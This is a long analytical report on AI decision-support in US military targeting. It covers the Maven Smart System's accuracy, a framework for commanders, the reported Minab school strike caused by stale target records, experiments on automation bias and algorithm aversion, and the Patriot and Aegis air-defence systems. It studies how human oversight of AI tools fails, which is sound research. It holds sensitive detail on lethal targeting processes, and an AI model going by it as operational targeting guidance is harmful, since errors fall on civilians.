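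CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026) reports that the system's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but it gives no accuracy figure. It mainly measures productivity, reporting that about 20 people in a targeting cell matched the work of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. An interviewee in The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence* likewise judges the year's progress by the models' speed, citing an 80 per cent improvement in delay.

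The Pentagon does not appear to have published newer accuracy figures. Image models have improved quickly, so Maven may now be right more than 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy may still drop in bad weather, however, since Shaya found large drops with a modern network.

Better figures may exist inside the government. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces image models for Maven, now has formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which describes a model and its performance. According to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*, the agency has accredited two models, one of them in its Maven programme. Accreditation would help commanders most if the model card gave separate results for snow, night and steep angles.

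### CSET's framework for commanders

Probasco and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper for CSET as a simple guide for commanders deciding whether to use a tool. They organise it around the tool's scope, its data, and how people and the tool work together.

A tool's scope is what it is for and where it works. Probasco and colleagues note that a model that finds flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston might not do so in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is very different. Operators can sometimes spot such a drop in performance easily, but not always. A tool with a narrow purpose, such as finding a sniper's blind spots in an image, is easier to test than an all-purpose assistant. Some uncertainty will remain however good the data is. After enough tosses of a fair coin, a person can be almost certain that heads comes up half the time but still can't predict the next toss.

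In the second area, the commander asks whether the training data supports the tool's conclusions, how people collected it and how often they update it. One risk is that a single busy sensor dominates both human and computer assessments of a place. The last area is how operators understand the outputs, including the risk that they accept a machine's answer against the evidence of their own senses or believe a confidently worded falsehood from a language model.

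The paper's advice follows from these limits:

- Commanders should decide when, where and in what circumstances staff may use a tool, and be ready to withdraw it.
- Operators should train on the tool's limits, and those involved in lethal operations should pass an examination.
- Units should undergo regular certification and share performance figures with data scientists and testers.
- Each unit should have a responsible AI officer to spread information and report problems.
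- That officer should document the tool's faults and users' mistakes.

The first of these has a precedent in the US Navy's Close-in Weapons System, a gun that can fire by itself to defend a ship. Crews may enable automatic firing only under strict conditions and by a known procedure.

The framework does not specify how far accuracy may fall before a commander should switch a tool off, and no single figure would suit both a supply forecast and a strike. A unit could set its own limits. For example, it could stop using a launcher detector in snow when fewer than 90 per cent of a random sample of the detector's labels are correct. Without such a rule and somebody to check the sample, a commander who can withdraw a tool cannot know when to do so.

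### What a useful display would show

Most of this could reach a commander in two or three lines. An earlier paper from the same group, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues' *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (2024), compares two ways of wording a forecast. One display gives a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. The other reports that unrest followed in 90 per cent of the cases where analysts had observed certain indicators. The second wording tells the reader what the number is based on, and it would suit target labels too:

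> The tool labeled this object a launcher. Analysts checked 60 similar labels from this camera in snow, and 41 were right. This input is unfamiliar because the view is 30 degrees steeper than in any training image.

Accuracy rates measured on small samples are unreliable. If 41 of 60 labels were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to 80 per cent. If 9 of 10 were right, the range is from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent, while 900 of 1,000 narrows it to between 88 and 92 per cent. If a display showed only "90%" for both of the last two, a commander could not see that the first is much less certain.

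Somebody has to decide which cases count as similar. Labels from the same camera, in snow, at the same angle and in the same district would be the best guide, but there may be only four of them. Adding every winter image from the past three years gives a steadier figure, but for less similar conditions. The display could show both figures, and engineers should fix the categories beforehand so that nobody can choose the one with the most convenient result. The checked labels should also come from a random sample of recent work in the area, rather than a test set in which half the images show launchers, so that the figures reflect how rare launchers are there.

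In this example, the flag is a reason to doubt the percentage, because the 60 earlier pictures were taken from angles covered by the model's training data. There may be no comparable cases, and the display should then show zero instead of a figure from easier conditions. The operator could ask an analyst to read the image, or wait for a pass from an angle that the training data covers better. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to such displays. The absence of a flag is weak reassurance, since Rudner and Toner warn that a model can show high confidence on something that nobody thought to test.

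A confidence score also applies only to the step that produced it, so even a well-calibrated score for the label "barracks" on a 2016 photograph does not show who is in the building today.

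## What happened to the warnings about old data before the Minab school strike?

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US target records still listed the site as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. CNN reported on 7 July that the databases holding those records had displayed warnings to check them before use, and that senior commanders approved the strikes anyway.

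The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Anyone can use satellite images to check what happened to the building, but accounts of what happened inside the US military come almost entirely from unnamed officials.

### What the public evidence establishes

The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence went up between the school building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which found that the dividing walls and separate entrances were apparently complete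 by 2017. *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (Harici, 2026), the fullest summary of CNN's report, describes a December 2025 image of dozens of children playing in the yard.

The school was also easy to find online. An encyclopedia article on doc.surf quotes Reuters as describing the school's "vivid website and yearslong online presence".

The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. The New York Times notes that no other country in the war uses Tomahawk cruise missiles, and it verified a video of one striking the base next door. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded that accurate guided weapons hit the area, rather than stray ones. If so, the missiles probably landed where someone had aimed them. President Trump at first blamed Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which is running the war, later testified only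 that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, as The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports.

The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian harm in war. It identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and counted at least 95 wounded. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a final toll of 156, including a six-month fetus, and said this replaced an earlier figure of 168. CNN, citing Iranian state media, reports that 168 children and 14 adults died, but the figure for children is probably a misreading of the earlier total.

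It is less certain whether the base was still in use. The New York Times says the IRGC's navy used the neighbouring buildings. Minab's mayor, cited by doc.surf, said the compound had been closed for about 15 years and only the school was operating there. If the mayor is right, the record was out of date for the intended target as well as the school.

### The record that nobody changed

People interviewed by The New York Times in March said that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sent CENTCOM data that coded the school building as a military target, and that CENTCOM officers used the data to produce coordinates for the strike. The Washington Post's sources (2026) also thought an intelligence error was the probable cause. These findings were preliminary, and investigators did not yet know whether the DIA held newer information.

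The Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) is the authoritative database for such records. It dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in updates. The DIA oversees it and is responsible for its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which is meant to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old.

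In 2019 an analyst noticed the school and recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the authoritative database, and the note never reached the commanders. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. Someone would have had to notice that the two systems disagreed and enter the change by hand.

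Reports differ on how old the data was. CNN's sources said the record for the base was more than ten years old, while The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that the imagery was seven years old. Both may be true if one figure refers to the label and the other to a picture attached to it. A seven-year-old image would date from about 2019, when the sports field and the separate entrances were already visible. In that case, the staff had a picture that contradicted the label and could have found the mistake by looking more closely at their own file.

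### What happened to the warnings

Three people familiar with the decisions told CNN for its 7 July story that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (quoted in Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). The MIDB and MARS databases both indicated that the information had to be updated before use. A senior officer had to approve a target before it could go on a strike list, so somebody with authority had to accept the old data. Two of the three sources said that commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. CNN repeated the account in a later story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen).

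CENTCOM declined to comment, and no published document confirms the account. The account is consistent with the images and the earlier reports about outdated data, but it doesn't establish who approved this target or whether that person saw a warning about it.

The summaries of CNN's report also leave it unclear how specific the warnings were. Harici says they concerned "certain targets". Xinhua's Chinese-language report, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), describes them as applying to information on Iranian targets generally. If every Iranian record had the same warning, it could not have helped a commander tell the school from a real base. It would still have been a good reason to check the records, since it could have been correct about all of them.

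Analysts had thousands of records to update and did not have time to check them all. Pentagon leaders were pressing officers for targets as the war approached, according to 袁's summary. The analysts started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most immediate threat to US forces. They left fixed sites for later, and nobody had updated the record for the base in Minab when the war began.

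This order makes sense for protecting American troops, and a launcher's position may be useless after a few hours. But errors about fixed sites can be more dangerous to civilians than a missile aimed at a launcher's old position, which may hit empty ground. If a barracks has become a school, the building is still at the recorded coordinates, and an accurate missile will hit whoever is inside. Staff who rank records only by military threat will tend to correct this kind of error last.

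US procedure offers another chance to catch old data through "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether that review included vetting.

Reviewing a target file is different from revalidation, which means checking an old record against fresh evidence before using it again. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that people normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and send any anomaly for computer analysis of old and new images. But reviewers who saw only the outdated information would have had little reason to suspect an anomaly, and could have approved the file even after reading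 it carefully.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have looked for a school from the start. CENTCOM's team of ten had shrunk to one full-time employee after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts, and Bloomberg's sources said no such specialist reviewed the site. Across the Pentagon, the cuts removed about 90 per cent of the staff who did this work. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Even a full team might have missed the school among so many targets.

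### How quickly a target list goes bad

A small rate of change can spoil many records if nobody updates them. Suppose that every record on a list was right when an analyst made it, that 1 per cent of sites change use each year, and that none change back. Of 1,000 sites, 10 change in the first year. In the second year, 1 per cent of the remaining 990 change, and so on. After t years, with a yearly rate of change c, the share of wrong records is

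share wrong = 1 − (1 − c)^t

With c at 0.01 and t at 10, this comes to 0.096, or about 96 records in 1,000.

| Years since anyone observed the site | Wrong records per 1,000, if 1% change each year | If 3% change each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 49 | 141 |
| 10 | 96 | 263 |
| 20 | 182 | 456 |

These rates are invented, and none of the reports on Minab gives the true rate for Iranian military sites. It presumably varies by type of site, since an underground missile store is harder to convert than an office on the edge of a town. An armed force could estimate the rate by checking a random sample of old records against new images and counting the changes. It would then know how often to recheck each type of record.

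A commander can use the total number of errors to decide whether to strike from the list, even without knowing which 96 records are wrong. A commander who considers hitting the wrong building ten times as bad as missing a real target should accept an error rate of at most one in eleven, or about 9.1 per cent. The ten-year-old list has a slightly higher error rate, so this commander should not strike anything on it without a new check.

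Now suppose the staff have time to revalidate only 200 of the 1,000 records before the war starts. If they choose at random, they will find about 19 of the wrong ones. The other 800 will still contain about 77, the same error rate as before. The commander would then have to hold back the unchecked targets or accept that some of them are probably no longer military.

Holding back also has a drawback, because the people and equipment in a base are likely to leave once the bombing starts. That is a reason to revalidate fixed sites before a war, when there is more time. In Minab, the United States had about a decade to notice the fence.

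### What part did AI play?

Albergotti reported in March that people were to blame. Former military officials and people who knew parts of the campaign told him that the base would have been a "deliberate" target, one that staff select in advance, and probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. A week earlier, officials had told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other software caused the mistake, but the officials thought human error more likely.

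Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on accounts from people involved in the unreleased inquiry, described a larger role for the Maven Smart System. According to EconoTimes' summary, Maven took in records that still labelled the school as an IRGC site and recommended attacking it on the first day. The system had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. According to Erfan's summary, some also expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not.

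Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence its software was at fault.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. A site from a decades-old list can still appear among Maven's recommendations, because Maven reads the database that stores the old label. In that case, people would have made the mistake and the software would have passed it on. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, although it also says that the school was on an AI-generated target list. "AI-generated" could mean that software discovered the sites or that it selected them from old records, and only the second meaning fits what Albergotti's sources said.

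Palantir's statement is mainly about the limits of its job. Maven may have worked as its designers intended while officers relied on it for a check that it did not perform. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The CENTCOM staff whom Bloomberg's sources describe may have shown automation bias, which is relying on a machine without looking for contrary evidence. The reports do not say how many people expected Maven to perform the check, or whether anyone had told them what it checked.

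The main remaining disagreement is whether staff would have caught the mistake without Maven. They might have, because they would have spent hours rather than minutes on a list and might not have assumed that software had already checked for problems. But the faults in the database were much older than Maven, and people had reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. According to CNN, the databases included warnings that the data was old, and commanders decided to go ahead despite them.

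Bloomberg's sources are better evidence about the inquiry, since they took part in it and spoke after investigators had done most of their work. Albergotti's sources mostly explained how the military normally chooses such targets, which is weaker evidence of what happened this time. Bloomberg's sources pointed to outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as AI, so the headline on Erfan's article, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes too far.

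The inquiry may not settle the question soon. According to lawmakers whom Cohen cites, an officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version in April, and CENTCOM has held it since. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM also restricted access to what investigators had learned from interviews, which commanders still carrying out strikes could have used to avoid similar mistakes. A US official said the delay was because the failures went back years, involved several layers of possible missteps and needed further examination.

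### What changed in Maven

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World, citing Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. CENTCOM has also added more public information to its targeting process and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

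These checks could be much more useful than a general warning about age. In the invented list of 1,000 ten-year-old records, 96 are wrong. If software compared old and new images and flagged 80 per cent of the sites that had changed use, along with 10 per cent of those that had not, it would flag 77 wrong records and 90 correct ones. Analysts would then have 167 records to examine instead of 1,000, and only 19 of the 833 unflagged records, or 2.3 per cent, would be wrong.

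Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published the real rates. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the new checks are as good as in this example, and staff could again assume that a target is safe to strike because Maven has not flagged it. Even in the example, 19 former military sites would go unflagged.

Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. This check would probably have flagged the school in Minab. But an enemy could list an arms depot as a clinic, so a mismatch is a reason to look more closely and does not show which source is right.

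Maven can still only read records in the authoritative databases and flag doubtful ones. A person has to make any correction. This separation is sensible because if Maven could overwrite official records, errors from one bad inference or a successful attack on the software could spread to every tool that uses those records, and the original entry would no longer be available for comparison.

But the separation also leaves in place the problem that the analyst could not overcome in 2019, because a label that an officer rejects in Maven stays in the database for the next headquarters to load. Every flag that an analyst confirms should create a task with a deadline for whoever maintains the official record, and block use of the record until that person resolves the task. The reports on the changes to Maven do not mention such a link between flags and the official record.

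### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The US military had made a similar mistake in 1999, during the Kosovo war, when an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had supplied the target, believing that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The New York Times attributes the error to outdated maps and poor intelligence work.

Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. For the Minab strike, CENTCOM officers were responsible for checking what the DIA sent them, but The New York Times notes that such information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war. Additional reviewers add little protection if each assumes that an earlier one has checked the building.

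In 1999, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that "Database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort". He said it had suffered because the agency's staff were spread thin. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, now says the targeting profession withered during two decades of counterterrorism. He told the Los Angeles Times that in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

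The CIA was wrong about the embassy in Belgrade from the start, whereas the building in Minab had once been part of a military base. A warning about the age of a record is designed for a case like Minab. It might have missed the mistake in Belgrade, because an analyst can misidentify a target the day before a strike. A new photograph also helps less with an office building, whose occupants may not be visible from above, than with a school that has a painted playground. For a target like the embassy, staff would need a different kind of evidence, such as confirmation from somebody who knew the address.

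### Which signs could have stopped the strike?

| Sign that the record was wrong | What happened to it before the strike | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the data needed revalidation | Senior commanders bypassed it | CNN's unnamed sources |
| Fence, entrances and sports field | Visible from above for years, but nobody changed the official record | Satellite images; unnamed sources for the record |
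| Analyst's note from 2019 | Stayed in a tool with no link to the official database | Unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times |
| School's website | Public, but absent from the target record or ignored | Reuters for the website |
| Alert from Maven about conflicting information | Missing, though some staff expected one | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
| Review by a civilian-harm specialist | Missing after the staff cuts | Bloomberg's unnamed sources |
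| Formal target vetting | Unclear whether it took place | Disputed or unknown |

The analyst's note was probably the most valuable warning, because it concerned this site and came from someone who had noticed the change. A link between two databases could have shown it to the people preparing the strike. The warning about old data was much less specific, but according to CNN it reached people with the power to stop the strike.

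Better software can deliver a missing note, but whether a commander acts on the warning depends on what happens by default when time runs out. In Minab, a record that nobody had revalidated could still go on the strike list if a senior officer approved it. If the system had instead kept such records off the list until somebody attached a recent image, the shortage of time would have delayed the strike on the base. Any image taken since 2018 would have shown the playground.

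## Do people rely on a tool more wisely when they see these indicators?

An operator can make two kinds of mistake with a tool's output. Over-reliance means accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator accepts 76 of the 80 right outputs and 14 of the 20 wrong ones. The over-reliance rate is 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent, and the under-reliance rate is 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent. The operator judges 82 cases correctly, only two more than somebody who accepts every output.

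A good indicator lowers the 14 without lowering the 76. The invented figures below show how this differs from making the operator generally more suspicious.

| What the operator sees | Right outputs accepted (of 80) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output alone | 76 | 14 | 82 |
| The output and a notice that the tool makes mistakes | 60 | 11 | 69 |
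| The output and the age of the record behind it | 74 | 6 | 88 |

The notice cuts both kinds of acceptance by about a fifth. It prevents three wrong strikes but causes 16 missed targets, so it is worth having only if a wrong strike is more than 5.3 times as bad as a missed target. Showing the record's age prevents eight wrong strikes and causes two missed targets, so it is worth having unless a missed target is more than four times as bad as a wrong strike.

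Researchers who only count acceptances cannot detect this difference. The tool gives 80 correct outputs, and the operator who sees the record's age also accepts 80, but six of the accepted outputs are wrong.

Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance, but operators may also accept a wrong output because they have no way to check it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is better than the alternative.

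### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to decide.

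In most rounds, a "team member" then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The instructions described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still being tested and trained.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Their willingness to follow the AI varied with their AI background, Horowitz and Kahn's combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

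The description of the adviser's testing is the closest thing to an indicator in this experiment. People who had done best during practice changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after advice from a well-tested AI, and 16 per cent after advice from one still in testing. People with little general trust in AI paid less attention to the description.

However, the description could not have helped participants make better decisions. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "extensively tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others, and the description had a likelihood ratio of 1. The participants could not have known this, so it was reasonable for them to prefer the tested adviser. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to a sign of quality, but it does not show that an informative sign would improve their decisions.

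Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, since the new answer may be right. Among people who had done badly in practice, Horowitz and Kahn counted the changes that corrected a wrong answer and those that replaced a right one. Corrections made up about 50 per cent of these changes among people with the least AI background, no better than chance, and nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This suggests that knowing about AI helps people choose when to rely on it. But the study did not assign AI background at random, and people with more of it may also have been better educated or more attentive.

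### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) repeated the test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who had also attended university and were 25 or younger.

The main result comes from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the civilians. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, AI background, attitudes to AI and practice scores. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4 to 12 per cent and 15 to 21 per cent, do not overlap.

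The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to the adviser's testing. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested than when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. If cadets respond the same way to real test results, they would make good use of the indicators described in earlier sections.

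It is less clear that the cadets' training caused the difference. They were much better at the task itself, getting 77 per cent right during practice compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who were close to guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also all attended one American academy, more of them were men, and they took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

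They also report that both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. Rejections of right advice made up about 44 per cent of the cadets' rounds with AI advice and 45 per cent of the civilians'. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the rejections seem to include rounds in which people already agreed with the AI and so had no answer to change. If half of the cadets' 516 rounds had right advice, they received it about 258 times and "rejected" it 229 times, or 89 per cent. But the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time in practice, so they must often have had the right answer already.

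Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only about 524 rounds with advice in total, so the 516 rounds analyzed seem to include some where the advice agreed. If so, much of the reported aversion is people keeping a right answer. This would also make the cadets' advantage on wrong advice look too small, since they started with more right answers to lose.

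### Explanations and strike approvals in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real AI targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the tool's recommendations.

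*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky, a law scholar, carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support tool. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and argues that legal scholars have often assumed, without testing it, that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's targets.

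This is good evidence against the view that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But the participants' approvals don't show whether they decided correctly. If the tool and the intelligence officers were equally reliable, the participants relied on the tool too little or on the officers too much. If the officers were better at noticing civilians, the participants were right to treat the two differently, and the explanations may have removed sensible caution.

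A comparison between two sources can also miss over-reliance on both. Someone who approved every strike without reading the file would show no preference for either source, so this measure would detect no automation bias. To find out whether the explanations helped, researchers would need to include strikes that the evidence showed to be mistaken and count how many of them participants approved with and without an explanation.

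Kahn and colleagues draw on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the designs that best counter automation bias make users think critically and verify the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "Barracks, 94% match with known military sites" gives an officer nothing to check, while a link to the dated photograph gives them evidence they can examine.

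### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examined what affects officers' trust in military AI. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services draw their generals and admirals, read descriptions of an imaginary AI technology in a large war. Nine features varied at random between descriptions, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept and how many civilians died. The officers then rated their trust in the technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

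| Feature | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

The officers' priorities were reasonable. They trusted precise systems more than imprecise ones and were especially wary of fully autonomous strikes. One wrote that a strike system with no accountable human should have "precision above 95 percent accuracy". When Lushenko showed them the same description twice, their answers matched 87 per cent of the time.

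Of these features, only precision describes how often the technology is right. An officer learns the number of civilian deaths only after the strike, too late to use it as an indicator. International regulation does not make one label more likely to be correct than another, though it may be valuable for other reasons. Lushenko suggests that leaders could increase trust by explaining how their policies fit with international law. If that worked, officers would trust the tool's wrong outputs more, as well as its right ones.

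The officers also never used a tool or made a decision with one, so what they said about trust may not reliably predict what they would do if they had ten minutes to decide on a target. Lushenko notes that trust may partly be a performance, since officers adopt the attitudes they think their leaders want.

### Has any display improved decisions?

| Study | What people saw | What the researchers measured | Did the display improve decisions? |
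|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | How well tested the adviser was | Changed answers | It could not, because the description was unrelated to accuracy |
| Kahn and colleagues | The same | Changed answers and acceptance of wrong advice | Cadets responded to it, but it was still unrelated to accuracy |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Explanations | Strike approvals | Unclear, because approvals may be right or wrong |
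| Lushenko | Features of an imaginary technology | Stated trust | Lushenko did not measure decisions |

None of these four studies shows that a display led people to accept fewer wrong outputs while still accepting the right ones. This does not mean that indicators fail, because the researchers were investigating other questions, mostly whether people prefer humans to machines. There is even less evidence on provenance, since Friedman and colleagues had not tested their display of sources with users.

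A better test would give two groups of officers the same mixture of right and wrong outputs, and show one group an indicator whose likelihood ratio researchers had already measured. The researchers would then count how often each group accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. Suppose, as in the invented example, that the indicator lowers acceptance of wrong outputs from 70 to 30 per cent, and of right outputs from 95 to 92.5 per cent. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, about 21 judgements of wrong outputs in each group would give researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first change. For the same chance of detecting the second, they would need about 1,500 judgements of right outputs in each group. A small trial could therefore detect the benefit but miss the increase in right outputs rejected.

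The setting matters as well as the size. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public, and the West Point cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of a course for taking part. The participants' mistakes put no lives at risk, and no enemy was trying to deceive them. Each participant worked alone with an unfamiliar adviser for a few minutes, whereas a headquarters uses the same tool for months and divides the work among many people.

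Participants in the aircraft experiments also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. This procedure is itself a safeguard, because it gave them their own judgment to compare with the advice. An officer who sees a tool's recommendation first may never form an independent view, so these experiments may understate over-reliance in a headquarters.

They also tested only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Some of the staff behind the Minab strike reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Assuming the intelligence was current because Maven hadn't flagged it would be an error of omission.

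### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a CSET paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), compares the US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, two air-defence systems whose crews make decisions with real stakes. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify them as friendly or hostile. Both can recommend a target for a human to engage, or fire by themselves unless a human stops them. But the Army and Navy taught their crews to use them in very different ways.

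Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. This made some sense against ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time. Critics said the training consisted of rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a human had confirmed the wrong identification. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that did not suit the mission.

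The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several sailors help identify a radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft might not be working properly.

In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship a year earlier.

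The Patriot crews relied too heavily on a wrong output, while the *Vincennes* crew failed to use a correct one. Teaching crews to be sceptical can therefore change which mistake they make without making them better at telling good outputs from bad. The *Vincennes* crew's own system already showed the best indicator, the aircraft's altitude, but they misread it under stress.

A few disasters cannot show which service had the better approach. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe both systems as successful overall, and the crews faced different threats. The 1991 manual also came after the shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what the *Vincennes* crew had learned. The comparison is better evidence of how much an organisation can influence its crews' reliance on a system. The Army's default setting, drills and past success pushed crews towards accepting the machine's answer, and a human confirmation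 step was not enough to counter them.

These lessons may not fully apply to newer tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) points out that Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. Instructors can teach a crew which situations confuse such a system, but they may not know all of these situations for a tool that uses machine learning.

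### Is a more reliable tool more dangerous?

The argument that Pfaff cited from Zerilli and colleagues depends on people watching a reliable tool less closely. People may also lose practice at the task and be unprepared when the tool makes a mistake.

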